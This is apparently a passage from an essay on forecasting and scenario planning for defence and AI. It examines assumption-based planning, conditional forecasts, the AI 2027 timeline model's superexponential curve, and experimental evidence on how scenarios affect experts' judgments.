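- *Scope* sets the limits within which the forecast applies, such as "if there is no war between the great powers". A forecaster can misuse scope by excluding whatever is most likely to go wrong. A forecast of American and Chinese computing power that leaves out a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, leaves out the case that worries defence ministries most.

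### Assumption-based planning

When the Soviet bloc collapsed around 1990, the US Army was planning how it would fight up to 30 years later, mainly by extending current trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the alternative that RAND developed for the Army. Planners take an existing plan, work out what they must believe about the future for it to make sense, and then go through five steps.

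Planners should identify the important assumptions, which are those that would require substantial changes to the plan if they proved false. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which shares the earlier report's title, calls these assumptions *load-bearing*. For the Army, one load-bearing assumption was that its long-range weapons would work. It also expected to fight alongside allies and had spent heavily to prepare for this, but that assumption was not load-bearing because the Army would have fought in much the same way without them.

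Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, eight of them unstated. Among the nine examples they published, only the unstated ones were arguably important. A planner who checks only a document's own list of assumptions can therefore miss the ones that could ruin the plan. Dewar and colleagues suggest finding unstated assumptions by looking for the choices in a plan. If an army decides to stress attack over defence, planners can ask what kind of world would make that the right choice.

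*Finding vulnerable assumptions.* An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it before the end of the planning period. Planners have to ask what could happen, which is a much wider question than what will happen. To stop people from extrapolating, the RAND team asked officers and analysts to imagine that they had woken from a 30-year sleep. Participants could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing the Army's role in it. Their questions showed which changes they considered possible. For example, one question was whether the United Nations now had enough military power to enforce its sanctions.

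Planners may have to shorten a long list of assumptions, but Dewar and colleagues warn against doing so too early. The assumption that the Soviet threat in Europe would continue once seemed certain enough to leave off the list.

A forecast should define signposts, which are observable events that show whether an assumption is holding or failing. A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. Technology provides fairly good signposts, because an enemy usually demonstrates a weapon some years before its army has many. Political signposts are harder to define. Dewar and colleagues point out that even if the United Nations stepped into the next seven conflicts, that would not clearly show it had replaced the United States as the world's policeman.

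Peter Schwartz, a former head of scenario planning at the oil company Shell, describes a success there. In the 1980s Shell was considering a very expensive gas platform in the Troll field off Norway, which made sense only if gas prices stayed high. Prices might fall if Western Europe stopped limiting its purchases of Soviet gas. Shell's planners asked who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, and their candidates included Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser. The example may be selective, since people tend to remember the signposts that worked.

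The last two steps are to define shaping actions and hedging actions. A shaping action is meant to keep an assumption true, while a hedging action prepares for its failure. Dewar's example is someone who plans to drive an unreliable car to a dinner date. Taking the car to a garage is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

There is little evidence that the method works. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing can prove in the short term that it does, and suggest judging it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar's book adds a few cases. In one, from late 2000, his team told a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom, which startled the head of planning. The company had started thinking about a downturn but hadn't finished when markets fell, so it was less surprised than it might have been but not fully prepared.

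### A plan to hunt submarines with AI

Here is how the five steps might apply to an invented plan. A navy uses eight frigates to hunt submarines in its home waters. It intends to retire them by 2034 and replace them with 60 uncrewed boats whose AI software finds and follows submarines.

The planners expect allied navies to buy the same boats, which would lower the price. But the navy would go ahead even if its allies bought none, so the plan doesn't depend on this assumption the way it depends on the three in the table.

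| Assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 the software can follow a quiet submarine for 24 hours in rough seas. | Software that works on recorded data fails in real storms. | It loses the submarine in more than half of the 2028 sea trials. | Pay for extra winter trials. | Keep three frigates until 2037. |
| The rival will have at most five convincing decoys before 2036. | The rival learns to mass-produce them. | Six or more appear in one exercise. | Keep secret which sounds the software listens for. | Leave room on each boat for another kind of sensor. |
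| The boats can stay in contact with headquarters during a crisis. | The rival jams their signals. | An exercise with jamming cuts contact for over an hour. | Buy links that resist jamming. | Equip nearby ships to take control. |

The planners can't watch all these signposts themselves. An intelligence agency is more likely to see the decoys, so someone has to tell it what to look for and whom to call. The rival could also hide its decoys, or display fake ones to make the navy abandon a good plan.

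The most troublesome assumption may be one that nobody wrote down. Frigates also escort merchant ships, rescue sailors and visit foreign ports, so the plan works only if the navy no longer has to do those jobs or has other ships that can.

### Other ways to expose assumptions

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) describes a quicker technique that intelligence analysts use, the *key assumptions check*. A group writes down its current judgment and every premise behind it, including the unstated ones. For each premise, members ask why it must be true and what could make it false. The manual's example is the sniper attacks in the Washington area in October 2002. Many people assumed that the sniper was a white man who acted alone and drove a white van. The killers were a man and a teenager, both black, in a blue car. With a check, investigators could have seen how little evidence they had for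 the van, and might not have overlooked other vehicles.

A group can do this in an afternoon, starting with only a judgment. But the technique doesn't include a way to deal with a weak assumption. The group also needs outsiders, because people who share an assumption may agree that it is well supported.

*Nearcasting* replaces many vague assumptions with a single large one. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Strategy Nearcasting* defines it as answering strategic questions as if transformative AI will arrive in a world otherwise much like today's. Karnofsky was directing grants at Open Philanthropy and wanted to know which projects to fund, but actions that would help under one theory of AI's future would do harm under another. He took the name from "nowcasts", which estimate who would win an election if it were held today.

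A nearcaster studying the uncrewed boats could assume today's alliances, satellites and batteries, which makes the question much easier to answer in detail. But powerful AI might arrive after 15 years of other changes, by which time the rival could have become an ally or a new battery could have made submarines quieter. Because the assumption is stated, a planner can still tell when it is out of date.

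A *conditional forecast* puts the assumption into the forecast itself. Suppose two analysts both give a 25% chance that the rival's submarines will evade the boats in 2036. One thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival will mass-produce decoys, and that evasion is 60% likely if it does and 10% likely if it doesn't:

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25

The other thinks that mass production is 80% likely but would hardly matter:

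0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.21 = 0.25

Their agreement is a coincidence. If the rival starts mass production, one analyst's forecast should rise to 60% and the other's to 26%.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because officials can't learn from a bare probability whether their own decisions would change it. But the answers are easy to misread. A government may double its sonar budget because it has learned that enemy submarines have become quieter. Submarines could then be more likely to evade detection in the cases where the budget doubles, even though the extra money makes them easier to find. The forecaster has to say whether she means "if we learn that the budget has doubled" or "if we decide to double it".

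*Robust decision making*, which RAND researchers developed, doesn't require agreement on probabilities. Analysts test a plan in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, then search the results for the conditions in which the plan fails. They revise the plan and repeat the search. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) discusses the method's use in national security.

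A small version is possible on paper. Suppose the rival has four submarines and *d* decoys, the boats can't tell them apart, and following each one takes five boats. If a fraction *a* of the 60 boats is at sea, the plan works only when

60a ≥ 5(4 + d)

The navy can cope with five decoys if 80% of its boats are at sea, but only two if 50% are. If fewer than a third are at sea, it can't follow even the four real submarines. The table's limit of five decoys is therefore safe only if the boats are very reliable, which planners could miss by examining one assumption at a time. The search can't reveal dangers that the model leaves out, such as jamming, however many times the model is run.

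### Dear's 60% chance of more progress

Some forecasters state exact probabilities but leave the event undefined. Keith Dear's *Exploring the Future Operating Environment* (2024), a paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes war between 2035 and 2050. Dear puts his probability in brackets after many of his forecasts, which is good practice because readers can compare it with their own. He gives a 60% chance that there will be more progress between 2024 and 2035 than in all of human history before then, but he doesn't say how to measure progress.

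Suppose progress means the rise in some quantity that started near zero. The forecast then comes true if that quantity at least doubles in 11 years, which takes growth of about 6.5% a year. The computing power used to train leading AI models has been growing at least fourfold a year, according to Sarma and colleagues, and at that rate it would double within about six months. A world economy growing at 3% a year would be only 38% larger in 2035. Average life expectancy has risen by about 43 years, from roughly 30 to 73, so it would have to reach 116 for the forecast to come true.

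The forecast is therefore almost certain on one measure and almost impossible on another, so nobody can score the 60%. Dear could instead have given a 60% chance that the world economy will be at least twice as large in 2035 as in 2024. People might have found 60% much too high, but they would have known which claim they were disputing.

He also doesn't make clear which of his probabilities are conditional. He gives a 70% chance that AI will research, invent and build better than people can, and then an 80% chance that well-run countries will be able to outperform populous ones. If he means 80% given that AI reaches that level, this route to the conclusion has a probability of 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. If he means 80% overall, he must think the conclusion could be true for other reasons, but he doesn't name them.

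Dear is clearer in other parts of the paper, where he separates what he expects to stay constant from trends and sudden shifts. He lists nuclear deterrence among the constants because, he argues, even a state outmanoeuvred at every turn by a superintelligent opponent could still strike back. Readers can easily see that this assumption would fail if an opponent could find or disable a state's nuclear weapons before the state could use them.

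### The curve in the AI 2027 timelines model

An explicit assumption can also have little support. *AI 2027* came with a computer model for forecasting when AI would match the best human programmers. One version extended METR's time horizons until they were long enough. Eli Lifland and his co-authors gave substantial weight to a *superexponential* curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

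If the first doubling takes *D* months, then *n* doublings take

D(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This cannot exceed 10*D*. If the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months, however short it is at the start. The table shows how long the horizon takes to reach about 2,000 hours, or a year of human work, from illustrative starting points.

| Horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 5 months | Each doubling is 10% faster |
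|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11 | 55 months | 34 months |
| 3.5 seconds | 21 | 105 months | 45 months |
| 3.4 milliseconds | 31 | 155 months | 48 months |

On the superexponential curve, assuming today's AI is a million times worse delays the forecast result by only 14 months. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve and barely on the measurement of what AI can do now.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal (2025) objected that the arguments for the model's superexponential curve were weak, that its curves fitted past data poorly, and that even the option labelled exponential was not really exponential. titotal wanted a model to have either a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone based decisions on it.

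Lifland accepted that the model was imperfect but called it the "least bad" one available. He and his colleagues had published it so that others could see and criticise their reasoning. One argument for the curve is that an AI that could match people on projects of any length would have no finite time horizon, so if such an AI ever arrives, the curve must eventually rise faster than any exponential. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the steepening has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

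Lifland had revised the model on 8 June, before the critique came out. titotal agreed that the new version answered some of the objections but thought most still applied. The AI Futures Project published another model in December 2025. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to differing views of how closely a model's calculations and graphs should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places. On this curve, titotal has the better case, because a small assumption with little evidence has such a large effect. But the dispute was possible only because the assumption was public. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another reader of the code says they had earlier set the probability of superexponential growth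 to about zero because it looked suspicious, but had missed many of the problems titotal found.

A run of equally long doublings would also be a signpost against the curve, which predicts that the seventh doubling will take about 2.7 months instead of five. But METR's current tasks are a poor test of this because they can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

### Why timelines differ

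Sarma and colleagues define *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Forecasts of AGI often differ because forecasters assume different answers to three questions: whether larger versions of today's AI will be enough or researchers will need new methods, how quickly firms and governments will adopt what works, and how fast AI will improve once it can do much of the research itself. Sarma and colleagues sort the experts roughly as follows.

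| Position | Main assumption | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Today's methods, with more computing power and small improvements, are enough. | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Moderate advocates of new methods | More computing power helps, but AI also needs better designs. | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s |
| Sceptical advocates of new methods | Today's methods will reach a fundamental limit. | AGI in the 2050s or later |
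| Economic sceptics | Adoption will be slow however capable AI becomes. | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no economic transformation before 2045 could both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

Sarma and colleagues also say what would count as evidence. If leading models can handle new problems that take many steps, the case for today's methods becomes stronger. METR's estimate that most of Anthropic's speedup comes from AI help supports those who expect fast improvement. The finding that only 18% of American firms were using AI at the start of 2026 gives the economic sceptics some support.

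Sarma and colleagues suggest two signposts that should make people who expect slow progress reconsider. The first is an AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, which is fairly easy to recognise. The second is AI automating more than half of AI research. This signpost needs a more precise definition, because the share could refer to hours, experiments or discoveries, and AI might pass 50% on one measure years before another.

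Language models wrote most of the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' report. The human researchers then checked it and removed errors, including references to papers that didn't exist. The report correctly gives four easily checked dates from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, compared with 2060 and 2164 in the survey a year earlier.

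But they also write that automating every occupation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This is a mistake, because Grace and colleagues had told respondents to both questions, "Think feasibility, not adoption." If only the question about occupations had covered adoption, the 69-year gap would suggest that AI researchers expect AI to spread very slowly, which would support the economic sceptics. Since neither question did, the gap mostly shows how much the wording of a question can affect the answer. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. They suggest that some people may have thought about adoption despite the instruction, or changed their minds after considering particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver.

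The framing of a question also affects forecasts, by more than Sarma and colleagues imply. They estimate that it shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years when the definition is held fixed. In the survey, people who named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. When people instead gave probabilities for fixed years, the 50% point was 34 years away, a difference of 17 years.

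Human authors also make such mistakes. Dear gives 2040 as the survey's 50% date, but he quotes the survey as saying that this date was 13 years earlier than 2060, which would be 2047. He also says the survey asked about "weak" AGI, although it asked about machines that beat people at every task, which is a much stronger standard. A planner who copied his sentence would get both the date and the definition wrong.

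### Danzig's remedies for failed foresight

Danzig accepts that planners should examine their assumptions and consider many possible futures, but argues that they will still be surprised. The United States designed its Abrams tank to fight the Soviet Union, then sent it to Iraq, where it used more fuel than local roads and depots could easily supply. Roadside bombs threatened the tanks and, even more, armoured personnel carriers. Signposts can't help with this kind of surprise, because planners define them only for failures they have imagined.

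Danzig therefore wants the Pentagon to prepare for being wrong. He proposes five remedies, and each has a price.

- *Decide faster, and delay some decisions.* Programmes now take so long that their premises are out of date before the equipment arrives. Danzig would shorten them and leave some design choices until late. Haste lets more mistakes through, however, and builders charge for keeping options open.
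- *Make factories more agile.* A factory that can switch products quickly can meet a need nobody foresaw. It will usually make any one product less cheaply than a specialised factory, and the government may have to pay for capacity that stands idle.
- *Buy adaptable equipment.* A vehicle with spare space and power can take a new sensor or more armour. Until then it carries that margin around for nothing, and may do today's job less well.
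- *Build more for the short term.* Equipment that lasts ten years commits a force to fewer guesses than equipment that lasts 40, but the force has to replace it more often.
- *Encourage diversity and competition.* If two services solve a problem differently, one solution may survive a surprise that defeats the other. The government pays for both, and needs two sets of spare parts and training. Danzig accepts some loss of efficiency and of "jointness", the ability of the services to operate as one force.

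The remedies suit some equipment better than others. The navy with the uncrewed boats could buy 20 at a time from two builders and update the software every month, but it couldn't do the same with a missile submarine, whose hull has to last for decades.

CNAS's *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), from the same think tank that published Danzig's study, argues against treating prediction and agility as alternatives. Designers need a forecast to decide how much spare room to leave and for what. Good forecasts can also tell a force when to change. The Pentagon knew by 2003 that roadside bombs could destroy its Humvees in Iraq, but it did not make better-protected vehicles a priority until 2007, when it fielded more than 10,000 in less than a year. CNAS believes that forecasts of rising bomb attacks could have brought the change sooner. They might have, but officials already knew of the danger,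 so slow decisions probably contributed at least as much to the delay as poor foresight. This supports Danzig's first remedy.

A forecast can help planners decide whether a hedge is worth its price, as with the navy's plan to keep three frigates until 2037. Suppose keeping the frigates costs $300 million, and not having them if the software fails would cause $2 billion in harm. Keeping them is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 300/2,000, or 15%. Analysts who put that chance at 30% and 60% can agree to keep the frigates without settling whose estimate is right, because both are above 15%.

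The navy can't do the same calculation for every precaution. Spare electrical power on each boat also costs money, and its main value may be in solving a problem nobody has thought of yet. No one can estimate how likely that problem is or how much harm it would do, so the navy has to decide how much to spend on spare power without a break-even point.

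## What a scenario claims and how detail misleads

A navy that pays for spare electrical power doesn't know what problem the power will solve. It could reduce the guesswork by writing scenarios and checking them for dangers that its list of assumptions missed. But a scenario can be convincing without being probable, and readers often can't tell how much of it they are meant to believe.

In the earlier scenario, a navy starts to shadow its rival's missile submarines in 2033 and sets off a crisis. The author could be making any of four claims.

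- *These events could happen.* A critic has to find an impossible step, such as a drone that must travel faster than its batteries allow.
- *They would follow from stated conditions.* The author says that if the rival learned its submarines were being followed, it would raise its alert level. A critic could answer that it would send out decoys instead. Whether anyone will ever follow the submarines doesn't matter to this claim.
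- *They are likely.* This is a forecast, and the story's details make it hard to defend. Even someone who expects navies to track submarines one day should give a very low probability to this sequence beginning in 2033.
- *They deserve preparation.* This depends on the harm and the cost of preparing, as well as the probability. A telephone line between the two navies might be worth its small price even if the chance of such a crisis is only 1%.

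Authors sometimes switch between these claims. If a critic objects that the story is improbable, the author can reply that it was only meant to be possible, and still ask for money to prepare for it. Possibility alone can't justify the spending, because many other disasters are possible and the navy can't prepare for them all.

### Kahn and Wack

Herman Kahn, who co-wrote *The Year 2000*, developed the scenario method at RAND in the 1950s, taking the word "scenario" from the film industry. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he wrote imagined histories of how one might begin and continue. These stories were mostly claims about what could happen, and they made officers think about the days after the first explosion. Critics accused him of making nuclear war seem acceptable, since in some of the stories one side could be said to win.

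The oil company Shell adopted the method in the late 1960s, and its planner Pierre Wack changed the method's purpose. He separated uncertain outcomes from those that earlier events had already settled. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, he wrote, people downstream can be sure of a flood within days. Shell's managers expected oil to stay cheap and exporting countries to keep pumping more. Wack's team looked at those countries' interests and noticed that some already earned more than they could spend, and so would do better to leave oil in the ground. Wack therefore made a conditional claim that if governments acted in their own interest, the future the managers expected could not last.

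Arab producers cut their output in October 1973, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Shell's managers had already discussed such a crisis, and the company's response made scenario planning famous. By 1981, 38% of the 1,000 largest American companies said they used it.

### Four cases from two uncertainties

Scenario writers use the words "deductive" and "inductive" more loosely than logicians do. In the deductive method, they first choose a framework, usually two important uncertainties with two possible values each, then write a story for each combination. Unlike the conclusion of a logical deduction, a story written this way can be false even if its premises are true.

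Suppose a defence ministry wants scenarios of AI and the balance of power in 2035. It asks whether one state will keep a clear lead in AI and whether armed forces will adopt AI quickly.

| | Armed forces adopt AI quickly | Armed forces adopt AI slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **One state leads by two years** | The leader can find its rival's missile trucks before they move. The rival gives way in a dispute, or sabotages the leader's data centres. | The leader's forces use the best models mainly for paperwork. The rival has time to catch up. |
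| **Several states stay within months of each other** | Both sides rely on similar systems, and commanders in a crisis have minutes to decide. | Ships, alliances and money still decide who can threaten whom. |

The grid makes the ministry consider dull futures as well as alarming ones, and it shows that a lead in AI may matter little if the leader's army can't use it. But it leaves out dangers unrelated to the two questions, such as an AI system that its owners can't control, and it doesn't explain how the world gets from today to any of the four cases. It also assumes that all armed forces adopt AI at the same speed, so it has no place for a state with second-rate AI whose army learns to use it first. Ding's history of technology suggests that this case could be the most important.

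The choice of uncertainties therefore matters a great deal. In *The Future Is Plural*, Hoffman (2018) chose three for American defence strategy: competition with major rivals, the performance of the American economy, and the strength of alliances. Taking two extremes of each gives eight combinations, and he selected a few that would be bad for the United States. In one, named "Indispensable America", China and Russia work together while America's allies have become weak. He left out the spread of technology, which he considered an influential trend but less critical to defence choices.

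A ministry could add more uncertainties, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, describes two attempts to handle this. Hua and Belfield studied European competition law using variables that could combine in 486 ways, so they mostly examined one variable at a time. That approach misses effects that appear only in combination, such as a lead in AI that matters only if an army can use it. Kilian and colleagues had 14 variables and 15,116,544 combinations. They asked experts what they expected for each variable, then used a computer to find four scenarios that represented clusters of answers. Four scenarios are few enough to work with, but they are unlikely to include a future that few experts expected.

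### A story built from events

In the inductive method, writers start with particular events and trends, look for ways they could be connected, and assemble them into stories. An analyst might begin with three facts from 2026: AI agents can find a forgotten security key in minutes, an attack on one shared service led to breaches at many Japanese companies, and most American firms don't yet use AI. She could connect them like this:

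In 2028 criminals use AI agents to break into a company that schedules cargo for a small country's ports. Few of the company's customers have the tools to check their own systems, and dockers have to work from paper lists for two weeks. An army exercise fails because its tanks are stuck on the quay, and a neighbouring state notices. A year later, during a dispute over an island, the scheduling service fails again. The government can't tell whether criminals or its neighbour is responsible. It doubts it can send reinforcements in time, and gives up its claim.

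This story ends in a strategic effect that the grid would have left out, because the effect doesn't require either country to lead in AI or either army to adopt it. The story also shows how each event leads to the next, so a reader can look for places to intervene, such as by having the ports keep a backup system.

But the analyst chose one outcome at each step. She could have used the same facts to write that the first failure frightened the ports into buying backups and that the second attack did nothing. She also started from events that journalists had reported, which probably made her more likely to write about crime than about a secret military programme. The grid at least includes every combination of its two uncertainties, while a collection of such stories could leave out most of the possible outcomes without anyone noticing.

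### The conjunction fallacy

Every turn makes the story about the ports less probable, as with the chained premises of the hidden-missile argument. Yet each added detail can make it easier to believe. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman studied this error, called the *conjunction fallacy*, in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). The rule that people break is

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

It holds because B happens in every case in which A and B both happen.

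In October 1980, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people to imagine that the tennis champion Björn Borg would reach the next Wimbledon final, and to rank several outcomes by likelihood. 72% thought Borg was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. That can't be right, because the first outcome includes the second, but a comeback sounded more like Borg. A separate test confirmed that people understood the statements as intended. People also made this error when money was at stake. In a dice game with a $25 prize, 65% of students bet on a sequence that could appear only if a shorter one they had rejected appeared too.

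The most relevant experiment was run at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second's was 0.47%. The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though adding a condition can't make an outcome more likely.

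Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. The group that read about the suspension alone may not have thought of Poland. If so, its figure may have been too low, and the longer version was a useful reminder. The experiment proves that the two averages can't both be right, but it doesn't show which was further from the truth. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and can show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

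They also found a way to reduce the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher figure for it. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. This fell to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Someone reading the submarine scenario could imagine 100 possible futures and ask in how many the rival discovers the tracking, then in how many of those it raises its alert level. This may work less well than it did with the survey, because possible futures are harder to picture than a group of men.

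*Burdensome Details*, an essay on the fallacy, recommends asking where each detail in a forecast came from. In the story about the ports, the shared service came from the Japanese attack, but the dispute over an island was added only because the story needed an ending.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Tetlock tested scenarios, which consultants often recommend as a cure for overconfidence, by having some of his political experts work through possible futures for the Japanese economy and ways Canada might break up. According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes summed to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada summed to 158%. Experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

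The following invented figures show how this can happen. An expert gives Canada a 78% chance of staying together and a 22% chance of breaking up. She then imagines five ways it could break up, finds each fairly plausible, and gives each 16%. Those five add up to 80%, which brings the total to 158%. If she divides every figure by 1.58 to bring the total back to 100%, the chance of a break-up becomes 51%. It has more than doubled because she split breaking up into five scenarios but kept staying together as one.

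Tetlock called experts who drew on many ideas "foxes" and those who relied on one big idea "hedgehogs". Foxes had been the better forecasters, but according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more among them than among hedgehogs. It also did so more among experts than among educated non-specialists. When Tetlock pointed out that their probabilities didn't add up to 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise. LeCompte describes the evidence that scenarios made forecasts less accurate as limited. It comes from few cases, and on a different question the possibility that experts overrated might have come true.

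### Evidence that scenarios help

Other experiments are more encouraging. Schoemaker, in *Multiple scenario development* (1993), asked business students to forecast quantities such as market share and profit margin and give a range for each. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which was probably an improvement because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Schoemaker suggests that scenarios use one bias to counter another, since a detailed story makes an unusual outcome seem more likely to someone who had almost ruled it out.

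If he is right, the same effect could explain both his result and Tetlock's. It would help someone who is too sure of one future and mislead someone who already takes several seriously. Friedman's overconfident security officials might therefore benefit. But they also tended to believe whichever statement he showed them, so a single vivid scenario could make them overconfident about that scenario.

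In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite of Schoemaker's result. They had psychology students forecast social trends over five decades, and those who read scenarios became more confident in their forecasts than those who didn't. Schoemaker's students had chosen issues they knew about, and his study had no comparison group. Either could explain why the results differed.

These studies all used students. To see what experienced people would do, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran workshops for American transport agencies, reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). Company executives, government planners and other experts judged investments in roads, ports and railways that would be needed over the next 30 years. Each expert spent the morning on one scenario, then heard in the afternoon how every investment had fared in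 all the scenarios.

At one workshop, experts changed 70% of their individual judgments after seeing all the scenarios, but their average confidence stayed at about 81%. In the morning, each group had worked on one of several possible futures, which organisers assigned at random. When experts changed their minds after that session about an investment their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% were against it. Someone who reads a single scenario may therefore end up planning for that one.

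At another workshop, experts chose between funding specific projects at once and more flexible ways of investing. The share choosing the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% after they saw several scenarios. This benefit doesn't depend on better probability estimates, and it supports the kind of adaptable equipment that Danzig recommends. However, the workshop had no comparison group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Phadnis and colleagues also can't say whether the new choices were better, because the results of the investments won't be known for decades.

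Meissner and Wulf found in 2013 that scenarios reduced *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same facts in different words. The students in their study also rated their own decisions as better, but self-ratings are weaker evidence. Companies that use scenarios have grown faster and earned more, but this may be because successful companies have more time and money for planning.

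The best test of forecasting accuracy comes from the IARPA tournament. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possibilities and draw decision trees, and probability training taught them to use base rates, take averages and extend trends. People with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and those with probability training did better still.

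The gains were small. On Brier's original scale, lower scores are better and always saying 50% scores 0.50. In a question's first week, people working alone scored 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. The result doesn't contradict Tetlock, who co-wrote the study, because the scenario course also taught people not to let the probabilities of competing outcomes exceed 100% and not to predict too much change. The study suggests that imagining more futures can help people who also keep their probabilities consistent, at least on questions that last a few months.

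### Possibilities without probabilities

Planners often use scenarios because they have no probabilities to work with. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) examines how governments use fictional scenarios to think about AI and war. It calls one approach *possibilistic thinking*, the sociologist Lee Clarke's term for concentrating on what an event would do instead of how likely it is.

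They give two reasons for it. First, people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero. Before September 2001, American agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons but considered the plot very unlikely. Second, for some questions, giving any number would mean pretending to know the odds. Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, and later called the estimate "complete gibberish".

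People can learn from a scenario without knowing how likely it is. In 2001 American officials took part in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack. It showed that hospitals had no room for a sudden rush of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. Those weaknesses would matter in many emergencies, so the officials could learn from the exercise even if nobody ever released smallpox.

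But possibilistic thinking doesn't show which of the endless possibilities to examine. Montgomery and Nelson worry that planners will focus on a few exotic ones, especially if they are frightening. President Clinton increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel whose central idea was biologically implausible. Montgomery and Nelson also cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, an event she considered very unlikely.

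RAND had a good reason to study surprise attacks, even if they were improbable. As Schelling argued, planners had to know whether their missiles would survive one. The danger was that the government would plan everything around these scenarios. Forces on high alert, with procedures designed for speed, are better prepared for a surprise attack but more likely to start a war by accident. A broader set of scenarios, including false alarms and conventional wars that escalate, would have made this risk easier to see.

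### Changing as little of the world as possible

To keep scenarios plausible, Montgomery and Nelson borrow a rule from historians who ask how the past might have gone differently. A good scenario should be a "minimal rewrite of the future". It should avoid heroic assumptions and major breaks in technological trends, and describe only what governments and armies could do, but still contain at least one new idea. James Johnson's *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* similarly builds imaginary but realistic paths to nuclear war.

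Montgomery and Nelson list some predictions that would break the rule, including any that require violations of Moore's law, an imminent "singularity" (runaway progress driven by AI), or machine-learning methods and datasets that don't yet exist. They published the list in November 2020, so we can check whether it would have ruled out an accurate scenario of 2026.

Part of that scenario would have passed the test. OpenAI had already released GPT-3, a language model that could write fluent paragraphs, so predicting that larger models would write computer programs required assuming only that the existing trend would continue. But reasoning models depend on training methods that nobody had yet applied successfully to large language models, so a scenario that described those methods would have failed. A scenario might have passed if it predicted only that models would become good at mathematics.

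Other developments would probably have looked heroic. Even in late 2024, the typical AI researcher expected a result like the Navier–Stokes solution to take decades. In 2020, many readers would have put a story about AI helping to speed up research, as it now does at Anthropic, in the same category as a singularity, though it is not one. Applied strictly, the rule would have excluded several of the developments that now matter most to forecasters.

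The rule worked much better for forecasts about institutions. Montgomery and Nelson thought it unrealistic to assume that armed forces would adopt AI completely and perfectly, because they have to buy, test and verify each system. Six years later, armed forces have only begun to adopt it. But the rule would also have discouraged Kokotajlo from writing the part of his 2021 essay about the technology, which proved accurate.

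A filter should be judged by the false scenarios it would have rejected as well as the true ones. In 2020 people could have imagined many astonishing breakthroughs that haven't happened, and this filter would have spared planners from considering them. No one has counted how many true and false scenarios it would have excluded.

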